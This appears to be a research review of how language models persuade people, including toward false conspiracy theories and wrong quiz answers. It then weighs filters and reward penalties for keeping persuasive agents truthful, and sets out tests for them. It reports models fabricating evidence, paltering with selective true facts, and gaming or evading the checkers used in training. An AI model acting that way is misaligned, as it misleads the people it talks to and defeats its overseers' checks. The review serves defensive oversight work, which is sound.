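*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) separately measured how much a language model influenced people towards true and false conclusions, with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it, and the researchers kept only those whose rating was between 25 and 75 out of 100. The model then tried to persuade the participant that the theory was either true or false, in a text conversation that typically lasted five to ten minutes. An automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true, so promoting a theory nearly always meant arguing for a false conclusion.

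The first three studies used versions of GPT-4o. One version had its safeguards removed and another was the standard commercial model. Both had explicit permission to invent evidence. A third version was the standard model instructed to use only accurate and truthful arguments. A model with web search scored each relevant factual claim from 0 to 100, and a claim counted as false if it scored below 40.

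Results for three versions of GPT-4o, from Costello and colleagues:

| Version and task | Belief moved in the intended direction | Average accuracy score | False claims | Conversations in which the model argued its assigned side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, promoting | 13.6 points | 65.0 | 26.5% | 97% |
| Safeguards removed, debunking | 12.1 | 77.2 | 11.8% | 98% |
| Standard, promoting | 11.9 | 67.5 | 22.8% | 97% |
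| Standard, debunking | 12.9 | 87.0 | 4.5% | 99% |
| Told to be accurate, promoting | 4.6 | 85.6 | 5.9% | 85% |
| Told to be accurate, debunking | 11.0 | 89.9 | 4.0% | 99.5% |

Without the instruction, the model promoted theories about as effectively as it debunked them. With it, the promoting effect fell by about 60 per cent. The debunking effect fell by 1.9 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published intervals allow anything from no loss to a loss of about 5 points, so truthfulness may still have made debunking less persuasive. The standard model also used few falsehoods when debunking, so the instruction had little to remove. An advocate who had been exaggerating the case for a true conclusion would probably lose more persuasive effect.

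The promoting effect fell partly because the model didn't argue for the theory in 14.8 per cent of conversations. In those conversations, belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points. The researchers read 60 of them and found that the model often began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the remaining conversations, the model argued for the theory but achieved only 64 per cent of the standard model's effect. By rough arithmetic, these two changes each account for about half of the overall fall in the promoting effect.

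Costello and colleagues attribute much of the remaining effect to paltering. The model could no longer invent evidence, but it could still emphasise suggestive facts and leave out their context. Under the instruction, belief still rose by 5.1 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. In the two studies without the instruction, it rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the equivalent quarters, close to those studies' overall averages.

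This comparison suggests that filtering out only false claims might weaken the promotion of false theories much less than the instruction did. This inference is uncertain because the most accurate conversations may have concerned theories with more real facts behind them.

The experiment tested an instruction, so we can't assume its results apply to an output filter or a reward penalty. An instruction can change what the model is trying to argue, as it did when the model turned against the theory. A filter only removes claims without changing the argument's aim, and a penalty acts only through the checker's verdicts. An instruction can also wear off with further training, as it did for the Old Bailey prosecutors.

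The design has other weaknesses. The accurate version's prompt both added the truthfulness requirement and removed the permission to invent evidence, so either change could have produced the result. Costello and colleagues didn't preregister that study, and they recruited its participants separately. These participants were on average about 11 years younger than those in the first two studies, although age did not reliably predict susceptibility.

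#### Four newer models

A fourth study, with 1,272 participants, used four commercial models with their usual safeguards and permission to invent evidence.

Results when the models had instructions to promote a theory, from Costello and colleagues:

| Model | Change in belief | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 97% | 40.7% |
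| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of these conversations and openly refused in another 15.6 per cent. Its developer had evidently built in something that worked at least as strongly as the truthfulness instruction, without any request from the researchers. The other three models could debunk the theory as well as promote it. When told to debunk it, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Gemini by 25.3 and Grok by 18.5.

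Participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok promoted the theory, it rose by less than 9 points, and neither rise was statistically significant. People seem more cautious about repeating a doubtful claim in public than about believing it. If an agent's goal is to get people to spread a message, a false case may therefore help less than the belief ratings suggest.

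### Persuasion towards right and wrong answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion with a quiz, so they knew which answers were true and could pay participants for finding them. The quiz had ten questions with two answers each. Some participants worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned a bonus for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

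People working alone answered 70.2 per cent of questions correctly. Accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points when Claude argued for the right answer and fell by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders moved accuracy by 7.8 points in either direction. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, the rise was 8.3 points and the fall was 17.5.

Claude changed people's accuracy more when arguing for falsehood (15.1 percentage points) than for truth (12.2), but accuracy had much less room to rise than to fall. Claude eliminated about 41 per cent of the errors that people made alone (12.2 out of 29.8) and spoiled about 22 per cent of their correct answers (15.1 out of 70.2), so by this measure it was more persuasive when arguing for the truth. A developer who reports only the average belief shift could therefore overstate or understate how much persuasive effect an agent loses by being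 truthful, depending on what listeners believed at the start.

Arguing for wrong answers also became less effective with repetition. Participants' agreement with Claude's wrong recommendations fell by 1.6 percentage points with each question, while agreement with its right ones did not clearly decline. When participants stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its later advice 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise. Confident participants may have followed less advice because they knew more, but Liu and colleagues found no such drop with human persuaders.

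An agent that deals with the same customers repeatedly may therefore use trust to regain some of the persuasive effect it loses by being honest, but a fundraiser that talks to each donor once would not. The quiz also warned participants that their partner's advice might not be helpful, which probably made them quicker than ordinary customers to notice unreliability.

### Whether inaccuracy persuades or only accompanies persuasion

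Most political persuasion concerns contestable conclusions. The largest experiment on it, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that persuasiveness and inaccuracy often rise together. The researchers had 19 language models discuss 707 political positions with 76,977 British adults. They automatically checked 466,769 factual claims, and 81 per cent scored above 50 out of 100, the study's threshold for accuracy.

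Effects of four changes on persuasion and accuracy, from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study:

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Prompt to supply facts and evidence | +2.3, averaged over all models | −16 for GPT-4o of March 2025; −14 and −10 for GPT-4.5 in two studies |
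| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 drafts (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |

The draft-selection method used a second model, trained on more than 56,000 conversations, to predict which reply would change the listener's mind most. Selecting replies this way made the messages more persuasive and slightly less accurate, even though it didn't alter the policy of the model that wrote the drafts.

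However, persuasion and accuracy can improve together when the underlying model knows more. Among open models with identical conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

When the researchers combined the most effective model, prompt and training, they estimated a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. The share of inaccurate claims rose from 16 to 30 per cent, and the number of claims per conversation rose from 5.6 to 22.5. These averages imply that the most persuasive agents made about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one, and about 16 accurate ones instead of five. Either increase could explain the extra persuasion.

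Several results suggest that persuasion comes from accurate claims, or at least from the number of claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. They also regressed average attitude change in each condition on the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones. With the total held constant, inaccurate claims had no significant positive effect in any study.

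In a more direct test, researchers told one model, Llama-3.1-405B, to use fabricated information. Its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence about whether lying helps persuasion, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

In the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent. Listeners also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

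Persuasion and inaccuracy probably rise together because an agent pushed to supply more facts runs out of ones it can recall reliably. An agent arguing for a housing policy may produce ten sound claims, then fifteen more based on weaker recall or guesses. If so, inaccuracy results mostly from the number of claims, and an agent that could find more true claims would lose little persuasive effect by dropping the false ones.

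The conspiracy experiment shows the limit of this explanation. GPT-4o made almost as many substantive claims per conversation with the truthfulness instruction as without it (12.0 and 12.6, averaged over both tasks), yet the instruction made it far worse at promoting theories. Many of the relevant true facts count against a false theory, whereas a housing policy usually has true facts on both sides. Truthfulness should therefore reduce persuasiveness most when the conclusion is false and least when there is plenty of honest evidence for it.

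### What deleted claims and delays might cost

If making more claims makes an agent more persuasive, a filter could weaken even an honest agent by deleting claims and slowing it down. The 2026 debating experiment is the best available evidence on this, although it didn't involve a filter.

Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the unrestricted AI models replied with 294 words in under a second. In one condition, the researchers held the models to the debaters' average length and speed. The models' opponents were 43 of the debaters who had lost to AI in the first study. Since then, these debaters had received about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

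The coached debaters still trailed the unrestricted AI by 4.1 points, but the difference between them and the restricted AI was 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The restriction cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Listeners' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, while their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell by roughly half as much.

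These results allow an estimate of how much a filter's deletions would reduce persuasive effect, using two rough assumptions. The first is that each deleted claim reduces the effect by 0.3 points, as the 2025 comparison of prompts suggests. The second is that missing claims explain the entire 4.2-point gap between the unrestricted and restricted AI, and that each further claim adds less than the one before (a logarithmic relationship). The checker in the example catches 90 per cent of false claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of true ones.

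Illustrative cost of deleting flagged claims from a 37-claim conversation:

| Share of claims that are false | Claims deleted | Loss at 0.3 points per claim | Loss with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4 | 1.0 points | 0.4 points |
| 30% | 11.3 | 3.4 | 1.4 |

The unrestricted AI's average effect was 13.9 points, so a fairly accurate agent would lose less than a tenth of its influence through deletion, and an inaccurate one would lose between a tenth and a quarter. Both calculations depend on the associations being causal and on the agent not replacing the deleted claims. An agent that replaced each one with a supported claim, as Furumai and colleagues' fundraising chatbot was designed to do, should lose less.

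It is harder to estimate how much delay reduces persuasion, because the experiment restricted length and speed together. A filter would probably take seconds, not a minute and a half. If checking a 294-word reply took 20 seconds, the agent would still deliver words about 25 times as fast as the restricted AI. Even with the experiment's longer delays, conversations with the restricted AI averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for the unrestricted one. But the participants were being paid, and a donor can leave if the screen stays blank for 20 seconds.

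Some of the influence an agent loses through delay might not be worth keeping. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to evaluate claims and think of objections. If so, a slower agent could be less persuasive because its listeners have more time to think.

### Running costs and training costs

A filter adds work to every message. In the 2026 experiment, the unrestricted AI made about six claims per reply. If a checker used one model call to extract the claims and one more to test each claim, it would need seven calls per reply and about 45 per conversation, before any redrafting. False alarms would add to this work. A checker that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of true claims would send back about a quarter of truthful six-claim replies.

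A penalty moves this checking into training. If developers check 100,000 training messages with the same procedure, they make 700,000 calls. The filter reaches that number after about 15,000 conversations, so a penalty could be cheaper for a busy service and more expensive for a small charity. This comparison leaves out the cost of generating the training messages, simulating the listeners and adjusting the model. Developers also have to repeat the training for each new base model, but they can often reuse a filter with little change.

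A campaign could avoid most of these drawbacks by writing one message, checking it carefully and sending it to everyone. It would lose some persuasive effect, since conversations in the 2025 study were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

False alarms are harder to detect under a penalty than under a filter. When a filter deletes a true claim, the developers can find the deletion in its records and correct the checker. A penalised model may instead learn to avoid that sort of claim. The charity's chatbot might stop saying that £15 pays for a full course of vaccines and say that every donation helps, because training sometimes penalised exact figures. The records of its conversations would not show that a figure had been left out. Since persuasion appears to depend on specific claims, avoiding them could reduce donations without making the chatbot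 any more truthful.

A penalty may also have an advantage over a filter, because training can strengthen honest arguments that work, while a filter can only choose among or repair what the model already writes. The Old Bailey prosecutors trained with a penalty did become more persuasive, but their gain in belief shift was perhaps a fifth to two-fifths of the gain without one.

That estimate of how much a penalty reduces persuasion comes from a simulated juror, as do all of Wei and colleagues' results on persuasion. The juror was trusting, so the results probably overstate how much persuasiveness an agent would lose by being honest with people. Abdulhai and colleagues' house-viewing results also rest on simulated listeners. The experiments by Costello, Liu and Hackenburg and their colleagues used human listeners, but none of them tested a filter or a penalty. The closest test of checking with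 human listeners is that of Furumai and colleagues' chatbot, which showed no sign of losing persuasiveness.

### From paid participants to real campaigns

Even the experiments with people may be a poor guide to how much influence a campaign would lose. Participants had agreed to take part and were paid. Conversations in the 2025 study lasted nine minutes on average, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sustain such demanding political discussions outside a survey.

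The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of the change in attitude remained one month after a conversation with GPT-4o. In the 2026 study, the average effect among people who answered a follow-up survey fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A filter that lowered the immediate effect by one point might make no measurable difference by election day, unless the campaign reached people shortly before they voted.

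Changes in attitude are also an imperfect guide to changes in behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two were sometimes uncorrelated and information-dense conversations were less effective at prompting political action. If that holds more widely, deleting claims could reduce a campaign's signatures or votes less than it reduces stated agreement. Hackenburg and colleagues' own fundraising experiment raised real donations, but of £1 at most, and about four and a half months later the conversation had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

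In a real campaign, the number of people who stay to talk may matter more than how persuasive each conversation is. If 2 per cent of the people contacted complete a conversation that moves them by 13.9 points, the average shift across everyone contacted is 0.28 points. If deleting claims made each conversation one point less persuasive, that average would fall by 0.02 points. If the filter's delays drove away one in ten of the people who would have finished, it would fall by 0.03 points. The campaign might therefore gain more from a faster checker than from one that deletes fewer claims.

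## Combining the two methods and testing the result

A reward penalty can make a filter run faster and use less compute, because an agent that seldom drafts false claims has few to redraft. The filter ensures that no message the checker flags will reach a listener, which training can't do.

### Why training can't rule a message out

A language model converts its score for each possible next token into a probability that is never exactly zero. Training changes the scores, so it can make a false claim extremely unlikely but not impossible. Kim, Thonet and colleagues point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) that this limits every method that relies on fine-tuning alone, including PPO and DPO.

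They also prove that, for some models and rules, no ordinary language model can generate exactly the distribution that rejection sampling produces. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely accepted conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Suppose a model writes a hard puzzle followed by an attempted solution, and a rule passes only correct solutions. The target distribution contains only solvable puzzles, so a model that reproduced it would have to recognise solvable puzzles as it wrote them. The theorem rules out a method that works for every model and rule, but a fundraising chatbot doesn't write such puzzles, and the theorem doesn't show that training must fail for any particular chatbot. In practice, what matters is how much probability the forbidden messages keep after training.

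### Training first, then rejecting

Kim and colleagues' method, GUARD, uses training to make rejection sampling affordable:

1. Developers prompt the model to follow the rule, so that a reasonable number of drafts pass from the start.
2. They train a copy of the model on its own passing drafts, moving it towards the target distribution. As the copy improves, more drafts pass and training speeds up.
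3. In use, the program draws drafts from the trained copy until one passes.

A second theorem connects the quality of the training to the speed of the filter. With distances measured by KL divergence,

distance from target to trained copy = distance from target to final output + log(1 / share of drafts that pass).

Neither term on the right can be negative, so bringing the copy closer to the target lowers the upper limit on both. If the distance on the left is 1, at least 37 per cent (*e*⁻¹) of drafts pass, and the final output is at most 1 away from the target.

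Results from Kim and colleagues, with the average number of drafts per accepted text in brackets:

| Task | Model | Drafts that passed before training | Drafts that passed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short text containing "amazing" | Gemma-2B | 0.23% (435) | 41.6% (2.4) |
| Give a story with a sad opening a happy ending | GPT-2 | 0.5% (200) | 30.6% (3.3) |

Prompting alone also raised the pass rate but distorted the texts, which became less varied and tended to use "amazing" near the beginning. The trained copies stayed much closer to the target, but they still needed the filter because more than half of their drafts broke the rule.

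In these experiments the filter was right by definition, because the rule was a required word or a minimum score from a sentiment classifier. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GUARD inherits the errors of a less reliable filter. GUARD would also preserve a chatbot's existing tendency to mislead with true statements.

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) extended this work with a setting that trades accuracy against variety. At one end, training behaves like ordinary reinforcement learning and concentrates on a narrow range of answers that usually pass. At the other, it keeps more of the original model's variety but makes more errors. They tested the method on computer-checked mathematical proofs, where variety helps because the only proof of a hard theorem may be an unusual one. A fundraiser might need variety too, since the same safe appeal won't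 suit every donor.

Other researchers reduce rejections without training. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) uses each failed draft to rule out similar continuations that are certain to fail, and *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) studies better ways to propose drafts when almost none would pass. These methods work best for rules that software can check on unfinished text. Truthfulness can rarely be checked that way, so training is the more promising way to reduce rejections in a persuasive agent.

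#### Charging the agent for corrections

Developers who run the filter during training need to keep the agent from relying on it. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, studied this problem with small drones. Their filter changes an unsafe command as little as possible before the drone carries it out, and the reward falls with the squared size of the correction. They warn that an agent trained with a filter may perform badly without it, and that penalising corrections can reduce this dependence. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) proposes a similar penalty for violations that would have happened without the filter.

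*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) contains a more favourable result. Training behind a filter still leads to the best safe policy if the filter prevents every violation and restricts the agent as little as possible. A truthfulness checker meets neither condition, because it misses some false claims and blocks some true ones. The charity would be safer deducting reward for every claim the filter corrects, even though no donor sees the original claim.

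### What the combination achieves

The earlier example with honest, fabricated and misleading messages can show what each part contributes. As before, the first checker catches 90 per cent of fabrications, and the penalty for each one detected is 1. The second checker catches 70 per cent of the fabrications the first one misses.

Illustrative share of sent messages that contain fabrications:

| Arrangement | First checker misses at random | First checker has a blind spot | Drafts that pass (blind-spot case) |
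|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 1.4% | 12% | No filter |
| Filter only | 11% | 11% | 49% |
| Penalty and filter, same checker | 0.14% | 11% | 99% |
| Filter with both checkers, no penalty | 3.7% | 3.7% | 45% |
| Penalty, then filter with both checkers | 0.04% | 3.7% | 91% |

When the checker misses fabrications at random, the penalty and the filter work better together than either does alone. Training with the penalty cuts fabrications to 1.4 per cent of drafts, and the filter removes nine in ten of those. When the checker has a blind spot, using it for both the penalty and the filter works no better than using it for the filter alone. The second checker brings fabrications below 4 per cent with or without the penalty, so the penalty's main benefit is then that about nine in ten drafts pass instead of fewer than half.

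Misleading but true statements remain about as common as before in every row, because both checkers test only for fabrications. Adding a checker that evaluates whole messages could reduce these statements as well.

The arithmetic favours using a different checker in deployment from the one used in training. It is also more practical, since a slow checker that questions a simulated listener suits training, while a quick one that checks each claim suits live conversations.

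### How different the second checker really is

The second checker's overall accuracy matters less than how often it catches what the first one misses. If it caught 90 per cent of all fabrications but only 20 per cent of those the first checker missed, about 9 per cent of messages would still contain fabrications.

A second model from another company gives less protection than an independent judge would. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By rough arithmetic, if each errs 8 per cent of the time, a second model repeats about 62 per cent of the first one's mistakes and catches 38 per cent. At that rate, the table's 3.7 per cent would become about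 7 per cent.

Strong commercial models shared far fewer errors with small open models (a correlation of 0.07, compared with 0.56 among the three above), so a small model might catch more of a strong model's misses. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so using one as a filter would cause many false alarms.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested models on a task closer to claim checking, in which they decide whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open. Nine models from seven families together provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these items were ambiguous and divided human annotators, so the models might share fewer errors on clear claims about a charity's figures.

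Shared errors may also become more common as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities improve, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same for more accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a separate class of automated judges.

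Developers can also weaken the checkers' independence. Two different models given the same instructions will skip the same exempted claims, and two checkers given the same fact sheet will accept the same errors in it. If both rely on one program to extract claims, neither will check a claim that the program misses. And if developers repeatedly choose the agent version that gets the most messages past the deployment checker, that checker in effect becomes part of training.

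#### One checker in training, three others in evaluation

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write medical and scientific answers that met checklists of criteria. One model decided during training which criteria each answer met. A separate set of three stronger models from different companies judged the same answers but had no influence on training.

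At regular intervals, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly accepted by the training checker that all three outside judges rejected. With a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and didn't grow.

The weak checker accepted about seven times as many bad answers as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They treated unstated content as stated, and they accepted answers that met only part of a requirement or only matched its general topic. A stronger checker may therefore make the same kinds of mistake, only less often. These figures are conservative because an answer counted as bad only if all three outside judges rejected it, which excluded any error that even one judge shared.

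### Five tests for the charity's fundraiser

The charity should first establish that the messages donors receive are truthful, then find out whether their truthfulness depends on the filter or on familiar topics. Comparing how much money different versions raise makes sense only after that.

1. **Violations, judged independently.** The deployment checker can't do this, because every message sent has already passed it. The charity needs a third checker that took no part in training or filtering and, for at least a sample, people who read each conversation beside the fact sheet without seeing any automated verdict. It should run the training checker on the same messages, using drafts from before and after training. If the share of violations that this checker misses has grown, the agent has probably learned to evade it.

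2. **Donors' beliefs about the facts.** Suppose the agent truthfully says that £5 pays for a dose of vaccine but doesn't mention that a full course takes three. Before the conversation, volunteers guess on average that a course costs £12. Afterwards they say £5. The true cost is £15, so their error has grown from £3 to £10, although every claim was accurate. The charity should ask some volunteers only after the conversation, in case the earlier questions put people on their guard, and compare them with a group that had an unrelated chat.

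Mahmoud and colleagues' results show why the second test is necessary even when the checker is accurate. With their stronger checker, judges who used the checklists preferred the trained model, but judges without checklists preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less factually correct, and the checklists hardly measured factual correctness.

3. **Drafts with the filter off.** The charity runs the agent with volunteers or simulated donors and records what it would have sent. If most drafts contain fabrications, as in the earlier example without a penalty, the filter is doing almost all the work.

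4. **Unfamiliar topics.** Testers ask about matters outside the training conversations, such as a recent earthquake or the chief executive's salary. Some questions should have no answer in the fact sheet, so that the correct reply is to admit this. Wei and colleagues found encouraging signs here. Their penalised prosecutors also used fewer forbidden strategies when they played a house seller and a nutritionist, roles they had not trained for. Coercion again fell more than distortion, and the same model supplied the verdicts as in training, so the honesty of the carried-over behaviour remains less certain than its politeness.

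5. **Persuasion at equal truthfulness.** A version that raises 10 per cent more money may simply lie more. The charity should therefore adjust each version's penalty weight or filter threshold until all of them have about the same violation rate in the first test and the same effect on beliefs in the second, then compare donations.

The fifth test may need the most people. Suppose each volunteer can give up to £1 and donations have a standard deviation of 40 pence. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-pence difference, the charity would need about 2,800 volunteers for each version.

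### How many conversations are enough

If the true violation rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *r*)^*n*. For 300 conversations, this chance is 5 per cent when *r* is about 1 per cent, so a test with no violations supports, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate below about 1 per cent. In general, the 95 per cent upper limit after a test with no violations is about 3/*n*.

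A test of 300 conversations with no violations can't show that violations are extremely rare. An agent that violates the rule in 0.5 per cent of conversations would still pass 22 per cent of the time. To support a rate below 0.14 per cent, the charity would need about 2,140 conversations without a violation. A single violation in 300 conversations raises the upper limit on the rate to about 1.6 per cent.

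The limit also depends on how well the auditor detects violations. If the auditor catches 70 per cent of violations at random, a clean result in 300 conversations supports only the claim that the true violation rate is below about 1.4 per cent. The test gives no limit for any kind of violation that the auditor always misses.

The conversations must be independent too. Three hundred chats with one simulated donor are weak evidence about other donors, and 300 conversations judged by three checkers count as 300 observations, not 900. When Hossain and colleagues counted every judge's vote as a separate observation, up to 28 per cent of their comparisons appeared statistically significant but were not when they counted each item once.

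An overall rate of 1 per cent could also mean that the agent misleads half of the donors in a vulnerable group that makes up 2 per cent of the total. If the charity is worried about elderly donors, for example, it needs about 300 clean conversations with them to support the same 1 per cent limit for that group.

### Choosing an arrangement for each agent

Test results that would favour each arrangement:

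| Agent | Filter alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity fundraiser | Few drafts fail, and donors' beliefs become more accurate | The trained agent passes every test with the filter off, and live checks drive donors away | Many drafts fail, so donors often wait or receive a fallback reply |
| Political chatbot | Most violations are invented figures or quotations that a checker can look up | Live checks block many fair claims, but a slower checker judges them accurately in training | Training reduces misleading arguments, but some invented figures remain |
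| Sales agent | Most violations are wrong prices, discounts or specifications | Most violations are misleading selections that only a slow checker can detect | Both kinds are common |

A charity that uses a finished commercial model has to begin with a filter. If the third test shows that most drafts fail, the charity could look for a better model or add facts to the sheet before paying to train a model.

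The case for using both methods is strongest for the sales agent. A single unauthorised discount can cost the dealer money, so a list of permitted offers is worth enforcing even if a trained agent almost never goes outside it. Checking replies against the list can't detect one that fails to mention a faulty transmission, so the dealer would need to penalise that omission in training.

Political chatbots are the hardest case because filters and penalties both work poorly when the checker mistakes disputed claims for false ones. If no available checker agrees well with a politically mixed group of reviewers, neither method is ready to use on disputed claims. A campaign could still restrict its chatbot to statements that people have checked in advance.

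### When to retrain

An agent's policy doesn't change between training runs, so a rising rejection rate usually means something outside the agent has changed. Donors may be asking new questions, or the fact sheet may have a new figure. Suppose the cost of a full vaccine course rises to £18 and the agent keeps writing £15 in its drafts. Updating its instructions may solve the problem, but if it still uses the old figure, the charity needs to retrain it.

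A rise in unverifiable claims is more worrying, especially after an update to the model. A statement such as "Families tell us this changed their lives" may pass a checker that flags only specific fabrications. A charity could count such statements separately, using a list like the one Wei and colleagues' auditor keeps. If fabrications fall while that count grows, the agent has probably replaced one kind of unsupported claim with another. For the same reason, a falling rejection rate after retraining is good news only if independent reviewers also find fewer violations.

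Other signs come from outside the conversation. Donors may cancel soon after giving, or buyers may return products because they differ from the agent's description. These outcomes arrive late and have many causes, but they don't depend on any checker's judgement.

Developers should correct the checker before retraining, because another run with the same one would reward the same evasions. They should be particularly wary of a checker that tends to accept doubtful claims. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared training on such a checker with training on exact verdicts and found that the lenient checker reduced true performance in every repeated run. A second lenient checker with a different design did even worse.

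Audits can supply part of the correction. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a method that adjusts training using human-style correctness labels for a sample of responses. In simple one-step decision problems, the method reduced exploitation of the checker and produced more correct answers. However, once developers use an auditor's verdicts in training, they need a new auditor for the next round of tests.
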